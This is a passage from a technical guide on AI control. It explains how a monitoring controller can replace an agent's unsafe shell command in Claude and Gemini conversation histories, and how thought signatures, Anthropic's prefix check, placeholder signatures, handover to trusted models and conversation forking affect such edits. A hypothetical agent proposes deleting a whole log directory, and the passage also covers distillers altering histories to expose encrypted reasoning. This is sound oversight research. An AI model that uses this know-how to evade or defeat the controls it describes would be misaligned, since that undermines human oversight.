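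The Fable and Mythos models and Opus 5.5 don't let the client turn thinking off. Sonnet 5.5 lets the client turn off the thinking before a response, but the progress notes between tool calls remain, so a replaced command can still follow a note about the original. Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 let the client turn thinking off at the three lower of their five effort levels. Anthropic reports that with thinking off, Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as plain text. The call then never runs, and the text stays in the history and affects later turns.

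Even when thinking is on, many steps in a run may have no reasoning. Anthropic says that Claude typically does most of its thinking in the first request after new user input, and that it can skip thinking in later requests that only process tool results, even at the highest effort level. Claude also tends to think less per request as a conversation grows. A controller with some choice about when to intervene could prefer calls that arrive without a thinking block.

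Operators can make such steps more common by lowering the effort or by telling Claude in the instructions to respond directly when in doubt. Instructions have less influence on Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's tests, an instruction to answer without deliberating did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above.

### Prefill and forced tool calls

On a self-hosted model, a controller can prefill the reasoning by writing its first words and letting the agent's own model finish the step. Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept prefills at all, and earlier ones don't accept them while thinking is on. The user cormierjohn reported an error from Claude Opus 4.7 on the forum of Databricks, a data company that offers Claude through its own service. *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message* quotes the error, which says that the conversation "must end with a user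 message".

This rule doesn't prevent a controller from replacing a finished call, because Anthropic's format puts the tool's result in a user message after the call. It does prevent the controller from steering a new proposal by writing its opening words. The controller can still discard the proposal and resend the previous request in the hope of a safer one. Any new proposal would come with matching reasoning, but the controller couldn't influence what the model proposed.

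Forced tool use gave the controller more influence. The `tool_choice` setting in Anthropic's API can require Claude to call some tool or one particular tool. Suppose the operator of the disk agent has defined a tool, `delete_compressed_logs`, that takes no arguments. On Opus 5, the controller could discard the original proposal and force a call to this tool. Claude's response would start with the call and contain no thinking block, so the history would hold a safe action that Claude itself produced, with no reasoning against it.

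Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, and versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos return an error for this setting. For applications that need a particular tool call, Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* suggests that the developer instead add a system message (an instruction from the application) after the latest user message. In the message, the developer names the tool, states that the call is required for this turn and tells Claude to begin its response with that call. In Anthropic's example, an online shop uses such a message to make Claude search the help centre before answering a question about returns.

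An instruction gives a controller less control than the old setting did, because Claude might not follow it and the controller has to check the call that comes back. Anthropic also tells developers to keep the system message in the history on later requests. The disk agent would therefore continue from an accurate record that includes the application's order to delete only the compressed logs, so it could see that somebody had intervened.

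The table sets out which of these options each model leaves open.

| Claude models | Reasoning from earlier turns | Turning thinking off | Prefill | Forced tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 | Kept | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Kept | Partial, up to high effort | Refused | Refused |
| Haiku 5.5, Opus 5 | Kept | Accepted up to high effort | Refused | Accepted |
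| Fable 5, Mythos 5 | Kept | Refused | Refused | Accepted |
| Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 to 4.8 | Kept | Accepted | Refused | Accepted |
| Opus 4.5 | Kept | Accepted | Only with thinking off | Only with thinking off |
| Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Dropped | Accepted | Only with thinking off | Only with thinking off |

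## Anthropic's check on everything before a thinking block

Anthropic's server uses the signature on a thinking block to check that Claude wrote the reasoning. For Anthropic's newest models, the server also checks that the client has not changed anything before the block: the system prompt, the tool definitions and all earlier messages. Anthropic calls this feature preserved thinking and the test the prefix check. The check took effect for API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, and on the two newest models it now applies to every account.

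A controller should be able to replace the newest command without failing the check, because no existing thinking block comes after it. If the controller changes an older command, every thinking block after that command fails.

### Models and accounts

Anthropic gives the coverage as follows, counting from midnight UTC on 31 August.

| Models | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
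|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Enforced | Enforced |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Enforced | Only if the request opts in |

The check also covers accounts on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Claude Mythos 5.1 isn't on the list, and it's unclear whether it runs the check. Anthropic tells developers in a migration guide that it doesn't, but in its general documentation on thinking lists it among the models with preserved thinking. Earlier models such as Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 don't run the check.

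On an older account, the server records a mismatch but doesn't act on it, so Claude presumably receives the altered history with all of its original reasoning. An evaluator with an account from July could make a retroactive edit on Opus 5.5 and keep the later reasoning, but a research team that opened its account in September would get an error from the same request.

Any account can opt in to the check by setting the `prefix_mismatch_behavior` field. Anthropic recommends this to developers who distribute tools for other people to run, because the developer's own account is probably old enough to be exempt but some users' accounts won't be.

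Developers who reach Claude through an intermediary are less certain whether the check will be enforced. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers, calls the feature "prefix-locked thinking" and says that enforcement on Fable 5.1 depends on which provider serves the request. Some providers already return the error and the others could start, so OpenRouter advises against relying on edits to history.

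### What the server compares

The check covers the request's `system`, `tools` and `messages` fields. Anthropic lists common practices that make a request fail the check, including deleting old tool results, putting the current date into the system prompt and adding a tool halfway through a conversation. If a message links to an image or document, the server compares the file's contents, so the same file passes even if its address changes. The client can still change settings outside these fields, such as the effort level or the maximum length of a reply.

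Some of these rules affect controllers that never alter an action. Suppose a controller adds a warning ("check paths before deleting") to one request and leaves it out of the next. Claude wrote its latest reasoning with the warning in the history, so removing the warning makes that reasoning invalid.

Let *r*<sub>k</sub>, *u*<sub>k</sub> and *o*<sub>k</sub> be the reasoning, call and result at step *k*. With one call per step, the server accepts *r*<sub>k</sub> only after the same prefix as before:

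*P*<sub>k</sub> = (system prompt, tools, user's request, *r*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>k−1</sub>, *u*<sub>k−1</sub>, *o*<sub>k−1</sub>)

Changing *u*<sub>j</sub> alters *P*<sub>k</sub> for every *k* greater than *j*. If the agent has taken *n* steps, each with one thinking block, then *n* − *j* blocks fail the check. If the edit is at the last step, *j* equals *n* and no blocks fail.

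The server treats missing thinking blocks more leniently than other changes. A client can remove them from earlier turns, starting with the oldest, without invalidating those that remain.

### Replacing the newest command

The disk agent proposes deleting the whole log directory. The controller substitutes the command that deletes only the `.gz` files, runs it and sends back the result, "/var is 88% full". The history contains one thinking block, *r*<sub>1</sub>, and everything before that block is unchanged, so the history passes Anthropic's check.

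Claude then reads the substituted command and writes *r*<sub>2</sub>, its reasoning about what to do next. The server ties *r*<sub>2</sub> to that version of the history, so the controller must keep sending the edited version from then on. If a logging program restored the original command at step 5, the server would reject every block from *r*<sub>2</sub> on, even though the restored history shows what Claude actually proposed.

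This explanation is an inference from Anthropic's description of the check. An operator can test it on any API account by setting `prefix_mismatch_behavior` to `drop_block` and reading the list of dropped blocks in the next response. If the edit passed, the list contains no prefix mismatch. Anthropic's token-counting service runs the same check, so a controller could also submit an edited history there before asking Claude to continue from it.

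If the controller wants to remove the reasoning for the original command, it should probably do so in the same request as the edit. Suppose the replacement happens at step 5. *r*<sub>5</sub> is then the newest block, so leaving it out creates no gap, and Claude will write *r*<sub>6</sub> from a history without it. If the controller waits until *r*<sub>6</sub> exists, removing *r*<sub>5</sub> leaves a gap between two other blocks, which the server doesn't allow.

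### Changing the command three steps later

Now suppose nobody intervenes at first. The agent deletes the whole directory, which brings disk usage down to 61%, then recreates the directory, restarts the application and clears the package cache. After the fourth step, the controller replaces the first command in the history with the `.gz` version.

| Step | Call in the edited history | Thinking block before the call |
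|---|---|---|
| 1 | `rm /var/log/app/*.gz; df /var` (replaced) | Passes |
| 2 | `mkdir /var/log/app` | Fails |
| 3 | `systemctl restart app` | Fails |
| 4 | `apt-get clean` | Fails |

*r*<sub>1</sub> contains the argument for removing the whole directory, and it passes the check because the changed command comes after it. This is the block the controller would most want removed. If the server drops only the failing blocks, Claude reads that argument, then a command that deletes a few archives, then three calls with no reasoning.

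Anthropic accepts this loss in at least one situation where editing is clearly justified. It tells developers who remove passwords or personal data from a history to also remove every thinking block after the data first appears. Claude's later reasoning might repeat the data, and the developer can't read the encrypted reasoning to check.

The controller can instead restore the machine from a snapshot and cut the history back to the first proposal. No later thinking blocks then remain to fail the check, but the agent has to redo any useful work from the three steps it lost.

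### Several calls in one response

Claude can request several tool calls in a single response. If one thinking block comes before all of them, a controller can probably replace any of the calls, because the check applies to what comes before the block.

Progress notes complicate this. A response might contain reasoning, a note, a call that deletes the log directory, a second note and a call that clears the package cache. The second note is a thinking block that comes after the first call, so it might fail the check if the controller replaces the deletion, even though Claude hasn't yet continued from the response.

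Anthropic's wording leaves some doubt about whether the second note fails. Anthropic describes a block as tied to "every earlier message", and here the changed call is in the same message as the note. But Anthropic also says the error text can identify the first message or block that differs, which suggests that the server compares individual blocks too. It is safer to assume that the second note fails.

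The controller could avoid the problem by replacing only the last call in a response. If it has to change an earlier call, it could leave out the notes that follow or have the API drop them. This may be uncommon on Fable 5.1, because Anthropic reports that the model sometimes makes only one call per response in long runs.

### Errors and dropped blocks

By default, a failed check returns a 400 error that includes the text "The block is bound to a different conversation". The error text usually ends with what changed, such as the system prompt or a missing message. A controller that resends the same request will get the same error.

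A shorter message that reports only an invalid signature means the signature itself arrived altered, cut short or empty. The settings for the prefix check don't help in that case.

The alternative to an error is to continue without the affected reasoning. The client turns on a beta feature and sets `prefix_mismatch_behavior` to `drop_block`. According to Anthropic, the API then drops the first block that fails and every thinking block after it. The response includes a list called `input_transformations`, which records each dropped block and one of three reasons:

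- `prefix_binding_mismatch` means that something before the block changed.
- `model_binding_mismatch` means that the current model can't read the block.
- `organization_binding_mismatch` means that the block came from an account with no link to the current one.

Taken literally, the rule about later blocks means that the API might also drop the reasoning Claude writes after a retroactive edit, because the old, invalid blocks are still in the client's copy of the history. The controller can avoid this by removing all the thinking blocks itself in the first edited request. Claude's new reasoning is then tied to a history without the old blocks. Removing them also removes the original argument for deleting the directory.

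Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 accept the `drop_block` setting only in adaptive mode. If the operator has turned off Sonnet's up-front thinking, or turned off Haiku's thinking partway through a conversation, the controller must either remove invalid blocks itself or leave the history unchanged.

The API doesn't bill for blocks it drops, but dropping them still costs money. Claude may have to work out its plan again, which Anthropic warns can significantly increase the number of tokens it writes. The company recommends dropping blocks only as a stopgap while developers change their software. It says that dropping blocks once, for example when summarising a long conversation, has little effect, but doing it on every request prevents the server from reusing earlier work.

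Fable 5.2's prices illustrate the second cost. Input costs $8 per million tokens, or $0.20 if the server can reuse work from an earlier request. If 200,000 tokens follow the changed command, reading them costs about 4 cents with reuse and $1.60 without it. A controller that made a similar edit before each of fifty requests would pay about $80 instead of $2 for that part of the history.

Lost reasoning can also affect what an agent does. Anthropic traced reports of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices in Claude Code to a bug that kept discarding earlier thinking.

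### Why Anthropic introduced the check

Anthropic says the check is meant to prevent distillation, which is training one model on the output of another. A competitor that collects enough of a strong model's answers, and especially its reasoning, can reproduce some of the model's abilities at much lower cost. Anthropic says people do this without permission on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts, and that altering earlier turns is a common technique. People had used altered histories to expose reasoning that Anthropic keeps encrypted.

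Anthropic also considers training a model on Claude's reasoning a safety problem, because the model could gain Claude's capabilities without its protections against misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. Anthropic began the check with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there.

The design fits this purpose. The check stops a client from placing existing reasoning in an altered conversation, but it doesn't stop anyone from giving Claude a false account of its latest action. To guarantee that Claude sees an accurate record of its own actions, Anthropic would have had to cover the tool calls as well. This gap is fortunate for a controller, since the check doesn't cover the edit that a controller most often needs to make.

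Anthropic says that changing earlier context also has legitimate uses, such as summarising long histories, inserting reminders and changing tools during a session, and that it will continue to support them by other means. It does not list replacing an agent's unsafe action, and a safety researcher who rewrites an old command gets the same error as someone trying to distil the model. The researcher can choose to drop the affected reasoning, but no setting on Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 lets Claude keep it.

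### Handing a step to another model

In a handover, the discarded reasoning and call were at the end of the history, so removing them leaves all earlier thinking blocks valid.

If the trusted model comes from another company, Anthropic says the model's turn goes at the end of the conversation, as text and tool calls. Inserting it earlier would change what comes before every later thinking block.

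The history can include a trusted Claude model's reasoning only if the agent's model can read it. The following table applies to Anthropic's API, and some cloud platforms allow fewer combinations. "Older models" means Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and all earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. Every model can also read its own reasoning.

| Model running the agent | Other models whose reasoning it can read |
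|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Each other, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5, older models |
| Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | Each other, Opus 5.5, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5, older models |
| Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Opus 5, older models |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5, older models |
| Haiku 5.5 | Older models |
| Fable 5, Mythos 5 | Each other, Mythos Preview, Opus 5, older models |
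| Opus 5 | Older models |
| Older models | Each other |

In most cases, stronger models can read the reasoning of weaker ones but not the reverse. Anthropic imposes this restriction as another defence against distillation, because less capable models have weaker safeguards.

This arrangement happens to suit handover, where the trusted model is normally the weaker one. Suppose Fable 5.2 runs the disk agent and Haiku 5.5 is the trusted model. The controller discards Fable's proposal and sends the rest of the conversation to Haiku. The API omits Fable's thinking blocks from that request, so Haiku receives only the visible text, calls and results. Haiku generates its own reasoning and the `.gz` command, and the controller adds both to the history. When Fable resumes, it can read both its own earlier reasoning and Haiku's.

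Haiku can't read Fable's reasoning, so any argument Fable was building there for a harmful action can't influence Haiku. But Haiku also can't see a sensible plan that Fable recorded only in its reasoning, so it may write a safe step that fits badly with the rest of the run.

Switching back works because the API never changes the client's copy of the conversation. Anthropic tells developers to keep sending the whole history, including blocks that the current model can't read. If the API leaves out a block because the model changed, that doesn't count as a change to the conversation, and the original model can read the block again later. The client permanently loses the reasoning only if it deletes the block.

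A controller might give Haiku, the trusted model, a separate system prompt, such as "You review proposed commands and write safer ones", and show it the rejected command. Haiku's reasoning would then be tied to that prompt and message, neither of which is in the agent's conversation, so the prefix check should reject the reasoning when the controller adds it to the agent's history.

The controller has two ways to prevent this. It can leave out Haiku's thinking block and keep only the call, which is how a step from another company's model would look. Or it can send Haiku exactly the same system prompt, tools and messages as the agent, without saying that this is a review. Haiku might then propose the same deletion as Fable, so the controller still needs to inspect the result.

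Some older models, including Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, don't accept system messages in the middle of a conversation. If the agent's history contains any, the controller should leave them out of the request to the trusted model but put them back before the agent resumes. Otherwise the missing messages count as a change.

An evaluator should also watch for model switches that the controller didn't make. If Fable 5.2 declines a request, a fallback setting can retry it on Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, neither of which can read Fable's reasoning. The agent's behavior could then change for reasons unrelated to any edited action.

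### Reasoning tied to an account

Thinking blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. If another account sends such a block, the API drops it and continues without an error.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the restriction. It limits what a leaked transcript can reveal, since encrypted reasoning can contain private information that a person reading the transcript wouldn't see. It also makes it harder for distillers to continue collected transcripts from a new account after Anthropic has banned the old one.

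An account is the whole organisation on Anthropic's own API, the AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, and the individual project on Google's version of the service. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation, or to the same AWS or Google Cloud organisation. A company that runs its agent and its trusted model in separate accounts should check that they are linked, because if they aren't, the trusted model's reasoning will silently disappear when the agent resumes.

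The restriction affects replication. If one laboratory publishes complete trajectories in which a controller replaced some of Fable 5.2's actions, another laboratory's requests to continue those runs will succeed, but Claude will see only the visible text, calls and results. The second laboratory might then mistake the effect of the missing reasoning for an effect of the replaced actions. It can detect the loss by turning on the beta feature and looking for `organization_binding_mismatch` in the responses.

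### Adding to the history instead of changing it

Anthropic wants developers to keep histories append-only, adding new messages without changing old ones. It offers several tools for this, which developers can use to explain, hide or summarise an action. None of them lets the client replace an old call with a different one while keeping the reasoning that followed it.

**System messages.** A system message added partway through a conversation combines well with an execution-only edit. After returning the true result of the safer command, the controller adds a note:

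```json
{"role": "system",
 "content": "The operator's software ran a narrower command than the one requested: rm /var/log/app/*.gz; df /var. The result above comes from that command."}
```

The reasoning and the call still agree, and the note explains why the result doesn't match them. No existing message changes, so all the thinking blocks remain valid. But the note reveals the intervention to Claude, so this method is unsuitable for an experiment that depends on Claude believing it chose the safer action.

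Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* says the note must follow the tool result. The API returns an error if the client puts it between the call and the result. Anthropic advises developers to state facts in these messages and avoid commands that appear to override the user, because Claude has been trained to resist instructions that work against the user. On Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a note directly after a tool result may have no effect, since these models can misclassify it as injected instructions.

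A beta option limits a system message to the current step. Claude stops seeing the text after the next user message (a tool result counts as one), but the client must keep sending the message unchanged. This is probably the wrong choice for explaining a substituted command, because Claude would lose sight of the explanation after one step but still see the original command and its puzzling result.

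**Changes to the tools.** System messages can also withdraw a tool or offer a new one. After stopping the disk agent's deletion, the controller could withdraw the general command line and offer a tool called `delete_compressed_logs`. This doesn't alter the rejected action, but it prevents the agent from proposing it again. A separate beta feature lets the client define the new tool at that point, so the operator doesn't have to foresee every restriction before the run starts.

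**Context editing.** The server can remove material from a conversation before Claude reads it, while the client keeps the full version. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that this never invalidates thinking blocks. By default, once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens, the server clears the oldest tool results and keeps the latest three. Another option also clears the details of the tool calls.

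After an execution-only edit, a controller could use this option to hide the original command. Claude would see a placeholder showing that something had been removed. The controller can't change the placeholder's text or select one particular call for removal. It can only set how many recent calls to keep and exempt certain tools by name.

Clearing the reasoning behind the command is harder, because the option for removing old thinking always keeps the thinking from at least one assistant turn. The disk agent's whole run is a single turn, so its reasoning for deleting the directory stays until the user writes again.

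Compaction replaces a long history with a summary. When the server does this, Claude writes the summary, and Anthropic's *Compaction* says the API then drops everything before it. *Compaction* from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gives a default threshold of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. The developer can replace the summary instructions and have the API pause once the summary is finished.

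A controller could use those instructions to ask Claude to describe the commands that actually ran. This would work best if an earlier system message had told Claude about the substitution. Without that message, Claude would have to infer what happened from a call and a result that don't match, and it might describe the original deletion as if it had happened. The controller can read the summary during the pause, before the agent acts on it.

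Anthropic also offers compaction on demand, so a controller doesn't have to wait for the threshold. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends this version for applications that must keep recent turns and their thinking. The controller would need to make sure the replaced action was in the part Claude summarises, because a recent turn kept in full would still show the original command.

The client can instead write the summary itself and replace the whole history with that summary and the new user message. This request contains no thinking blocks, so the prefix check has nothing to reject. Anthropic recommends this simple method to developers who do their own compaction. It says that Claude models have been trained on long tasks with this method and that it performs about as well as more elaborate ones for most work.

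Of these tools, a summary written by the client comes closest to replacing an action. The controller can write that the agent deleted the compressed logs and that the disk is now 88% full. If the controller had run the `.gz` command but left only the original call in the history, this summary would describe the machine more accurately than the history did. The agent would continue from a consistent account, but it would see the deletion only in the summary, without a record of making the call or any of its earlier reasoning.

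## Google's thought signatures on function calls

Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning in a separate block, so a controller can change a command without touching the signature. In generateContent, the older of the two main APIs for Google's Gemini models, the signature is attached to the tool call itself, which Google calls a function call. A controller that replaces the call must therefore keep, remove or replace its signature. Google documents a placeholder signature for calls that Gemini didn't write. Google's newer Interactions API moves the signature to a separate step and, by default, stores the whole conversation on Google's servers.

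### Where the signature sits

A message in generateContent consists of parts, such as a piece of text or a function call. When a Gemini 3 model makes a call, the part with the function's name and arguments also has a `thoughtSignature` field. If the model makes several calls in one response, only the first has a signature. If it receives each result before making the next call, every call has one. A reply without calls may have a signature on its last part, and the client can omit that one without an error.

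Google compares the signature to a saved state from which Gemini resumes its reasoning once a function's result arrives. Google tells developers to return each signature in the part where they received it. It also tells them not to merge that part with another, because the signature's position shows where in the conversation the reasoning belongs.

Turning down the reasoning doesn't remove the requirement. Even at the `minimal` thinking level, Gemini 3 models expect their signatures back.

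Google also offers Gemini through its own version of Chat Completions, where the signature is stored in each signed call, in a field called `extra_content`. OpenAI's format has no such field, so a client written for OpenAI's models might drop the signature, and the next request would fail.

### Which calls the server checks

On Gemini 3, the server requires signatures only in the current turn. According to Google, this turn is everything in the history after the latest user message with ordinary content, such as text. Function results don't count as ordinary content. The first call in each step of the turn must have a signature. If one is missing, the server returns a 400 error that identifies the call and its position in the history.

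The disk agent deletes the log directory, recreates it, restarts the application and clears the package cache. All four calls follow a single user message, so all four need signatures. Once the user writes "Now check /home", the server no longer checks those signatures, and the client can leave out any of them.

As a workaround, the controller could add a user message such as "Continue" after returning the result of a replaced command. According to Google's description, that message starts a new turn, so the controller could then remove the replaced call's signature along with the reasoning behind the original command. However, the agent would see an extra message, so an evaluator would need to add the same message to unedited runs for a fair comparison.

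Gemini 2.5 models are more permissive. They put a signature on the first part of any response that contains a call, but the client doesn't have to return it. With these models, a controller can replace a command and drop the reasoning.

Google doesn't describe a check like Anthropic's, which covers everything before a thinking block. Under the documented rules, a controller could change the first of the four commands and keep the three later signatures. Gemini would then presumably recover its reasoning about recreating a directory, even though the edited history doesn't show it deleting that directory.

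### Replacing the disk agent's command

Suppose the disk agent runs on Gemini 3 and has just proposed to delete the whole log directory. After the controller substitutes the narrower command, the model's message looks like this:

```json
{"role": "model",
 "parts": [
   {"functionCall": {
      "name": "run_shell",
      "args": {"command": "rm /var/log/app/*.gz; df /var"}},
    "thoughtSignature": "Xk3v..."}]}
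```

Editing a function call but keeping its original signature breaks Google's instruction to return the part exactly as the model produced it. But Google describes an error only for a missing signature, and doesn't say whether the server compares the arguments with the signature.

If the server accepts the message and recovers the reasoning, Gemini's context will contain the same contradiction as Claude's, with an argument for deleting the directory followed by a command that deletes only the `.gz` files. The server might instead accept the message but discard the reasoning. Neither case produces an error, so the lack of one doesn't show which happened. An evaluator could continue the run many times with the original signature and many times with the placeholder, then compare what the agent does next. A clear difference would suggest that the original reasoning had reached the model.

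**Removing the signature** in the current turn produces the 400 error. Google is stricter here than Anthropic, whose API lets the client leave out all the thinking in a turn.

The server skips signature validation if the client sets the `thoughtSignature` field to the placeholder `skip_thought_signature_validator`. Google's developer documentation also lists `context_engineering_is_the_way_to_go`, but the Google Cloud documentation lists only the first value. Gemini should then receive the new command without the reasoning behind the old one, because there is no signature from which to recover it.

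The edit is then consistent, unless something earlier in the history commits the agent to deleting the directory. If the controller keeps the earlier signatures, the history should still contain the reasoning from previous steps, so the agent loses only its reasoning from the edited step.

Google says that inserting custom function calls is "strongly discouraged". In its Google Cloud documentation, it calls the placeholder a last resort that will harm the model's performance, but it doesn't say by how much or explain what the model receives in place of the reasoning. Gemini might treat the step as one it took without thinking, or the gap might be unlike anything in its training data.

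| Signature on the replaced call | Server's response | What Google leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Original kept | Not documented | Whether the server checks the arguments, and whether the model still gets the reasoning |
| Removed | 400 error in the current turn; accepted in earlier turns | How much the missing reasoning affects later turns |
| Placeholder | Accepted | The size of the performance loss, and what replaces the reasoning |

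### Whether the signature covers the command

Google's generateContent delivers the signature and the function call in the same part, so Google could have computed the signature over the command as well as the reasoning. The timing argument that applied to Claude doesn't directly apply here, because Claude's signature reaches the client before the tool call starts.

Google's *Gemini thinking* shows that when the Interactions API streams a response, the signature arrives at the end of a thought step, before the next step begins. A signature sent at that point probably doesn't depend on a command that comes later. If Google uses the same kind of signature in generateContent, that API should accept a changed command too.

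A January 2026 post on Google's developer forum, *Inconsistent thought_signature generation in parallel function calls*, provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. In the developer's logs from two tests of Gemini 3 Flash, the same 48-character signature appears on calls to three different functions. A signature computed over the call should differ each time. But a string that short can't hold much reasoning, so it might be a stock value for steps with little or no thinking. The developer also seems to have anonymised the examples and could have pasted in the same signature throughout.

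In Google's sample code, the model calls a weather function with an argument named `location`, and the client sends the call back with the same signature but the argument renamed `city`. This is probably a mistake in the example, so it isn't evidence of what the server accepts.

An operator can settle whether the server accepts such an edit by changing one harmless argument, keeping the signature and sending the request.

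### Several calls at once

When Gemini makes parallel calls, only the first has a signature. Suppose one response from the disk agent lists the largest files in `/home` first and deletes the log directory second. The controller can replace the deletion without altering a signed part. The reasoning behind both calls stays in the history.

If the deletion comes first and the controller removes it, the listing becomes the first call in the step and has no signature. The server should then reject the request. The controller could attach the placeholder to the listing, but moving the deletion's signature there would break Google's rule that signatures must be returned in their original parts.

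The client must also send all the parallel calls first and then all their results. The server returns a 400 error if each result directly follows its own call. A controller that reviews and records calls one at a time could trigger this error.

The forum post may show a related problem. The developer received three parallel calls, returned them with the signatures Google had supplied, and got an error about a missing signature on a later call. Under Google's rules, only the first call should have needed one. In one test the error was for the second call, in content block 4, and in the other it was for the third call, in content block 6. Those positions would make sense if the developer's program had stored each call as a separate step followed by its result. Every call would then need its own signature.

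That explanation may not cover every case. Another developer reported the same error on Gemini 3 Pro after returning the model's message unchanged, and a later reply said Google had apparently reproduced the problem. Developers whose controllers use parallel calls should therefore test them unedited first, so they don't mistake this error for one caused by their edits.

### Handing the step to another model

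The placeholder suits handover well. Google lists two situations in which a client may need it, one of which is transferring a history from another model that doesn't produce thought signatures. In a handover, the trusted model's call is a small piece of such a history.

In the history, the controller replaces Gemini's proposed call and its signature with the trusted model's call and a placeholder signature. Gemini's earlier calls keep their real signatures.

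The controller can't turn the trusted model's reasoning into a signature, because only Google can create valid ones. If that reasoning is readable, the controller could include it as ordinary text before the function call, where it would appear as part of Gemini's own visible reply.

The other situation Google lists is closer to rewriting. A client may need to tell Gemini about calls that the client itself made by a fixed rule. A controller that always replaces `rm -rf` on a log directory with a command for the `.gz` files does something similar, although Google doesn't mention replacing a call that Gemini proposed.

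If the trusted model is another Gemini model, its call may come with its own signature. For generateContent, Google doesn't say whether one Gemini model can read another's signature. For the Interactions API, it tells developers to keep sending the previous model's thought steps after switching models because the server manages compatibility. That could mean the new model reads the old reasoning or the server silently removes it. An evaluator comparing different trusted models could use the placeholder with all of them, so that none supplies reasoning that the others can't.

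### Gemini 4

Google set out these validation rules for Gemini 3, and it's unclear whether the Gemini 4 models follow them. Google made the first Gemini 4 model, Gemini 4 Argon, generally available on 13 October 2026. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, a later model, Gemini 4 Neon, supports function calling and is available through generateContent, the Interactions API and Chat Completions.

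Two requests would test the main rules on any of these models. The first omits the signature from a function call in the current turn. If the server returns the 400 error, the second repeats the request with the placeholder in place of the signature.

The position of the signature appears unchanged on the Interactions API. Google's *Introducing Tool Retrieval in the Gemini API* gives an example in which Gemini 4 Hydrogen looks up a refund tool and then calls it. The two lookup steps have signatures, but the call to the refund tool doesn't.

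### Steps in the Interactions API

The Interactions API became generally available in June 2026. Google's *Interactions API* says that new models and features will launch on that API and describes generateContent as legacy but fully supported.

This API records a conversation as a list of steps: the user's input, the model's thoughts, function calls, function results and the model's output. Each thought step contains a signature and sometimes a summary. Steps for built-in tools such as Google Search can also have signatures, but ordinary function calls never do. This layout is similar to Anthropic's, which also puts the reasoning and the command in separate objects.

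A client can set `store` to `false` and send the full history itself. A controller can then change the command in a `function_call` step without editing anything that has a signature, but the thought step before it still contains the reasoning for the original command. Google says clients must return thought steps exactly as they received them and should not remove any, but it doesn't say whether the server enforces this. Google documents the placeholder for generateContent and doesn't say whether it works in a thought step.

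### Stored conversations and branches

By default, the server stores each request and its response as an interaction and handles the thoughts and signatures. The client answers a call with a `function_result` that contains the call's identifier and function name but not its arguments. A controller that runs a narrower command and returns the output therefore makes an execution-only edit, as with other stored conversations.

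The controller can't correct the stored call. Google's *Gemini Interactions API* describes operations for creating, retrieving, cancelling and deleting interactions, but none for editing one. Deleting the interaction that contains the call doesn't replace the call.

However, *Gemini Interactions API Quick Start* (Schmid, 2026) shows that a client can "fork" a conversation by continuing from an older identifier. The new branch then omits the later interactions. Schmid, who works with developers at Google DeepMind, demonstrates this with a simple chat in which a second question branches off from the first exchange.

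A controller could use the same feature to replace an action. Suppose the disk agent first measures the directories under `/var` and proposes the deletion only after seeing their sizes. The stored conversation and the branch would look like this:

| Interaction | Input | Gemini's response |
|---|---|---|
| A | "The disk is 97% full. Free some space." | A call to measure the directories |
| B, continuing from A | The directory sizes | A call to delete the whole log directory |
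| C, also continuing from A | The directory sizes, a call to delete the `.gz` files, and "/var is 88% full" | The agent's next step |

Interaction C leaves out the original deletion and the reasoning for it, but the server keeps Gemini's reasoning from interaction A. If this works, the edit is consistent. The API accepts a list of steps as input, and clients that manage their own history already send function calls in this form. But Google gives no example of a client adding its own function call to a stored conversation, so an operator would need to test it. If the test fails, the controller can send the full history without using storage.

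The controller can also use a branch to get Gemini to write a safer call itself. It could return to interaction A, send the directory sizes again and offer only `delete_compressed_logs`. Setting `tool_choice` to `any` should make Gemini call a tool, and the new call would come with Gemini's own reasoning. The tools, system instruction and generation settings apply only to the request that contains them, so the controller could restore the general shell tool on the next request. Changing the tools makes the server reprocess the conversation, which adds cost and delay.

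Branching works only while Google keeps the earlier interaction. Paying customers can shorten the retention period from the default 55 days to as little as 7, so anyone who plans to rerun edited trajectories should check this setting. An evaluator can also retrieve a stored interaction to see which version of a call it contains.

### Adding instructions to a stored conversation

A preview feature from December 2026 lets developers add instructions to a stored conversation without changing earlier steps. Google's *Introducing mid-conversation instructions in the Gemini API* describes a new kind of step, `system_input`, for all Gemini 4 models. A `system_input` step has the same authority as the original system instruction and stays in effect for the rest of the session.

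After an execution-only edit, the controller could use such a step to explain that it had run a narrower command. But Google says the step goes directly before a user message and allows only one per turn. During a long run, the only new input may be function results, so the controller might have to wait for the user to write again or add a user message itself.

The same step can remove one tool and add another, as Anthropic's system messages can. Google warns that these changes only steer the model, and that the application should still authorise every function call before running it.

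## OpenAI's encrypted reasoning and stored conversations

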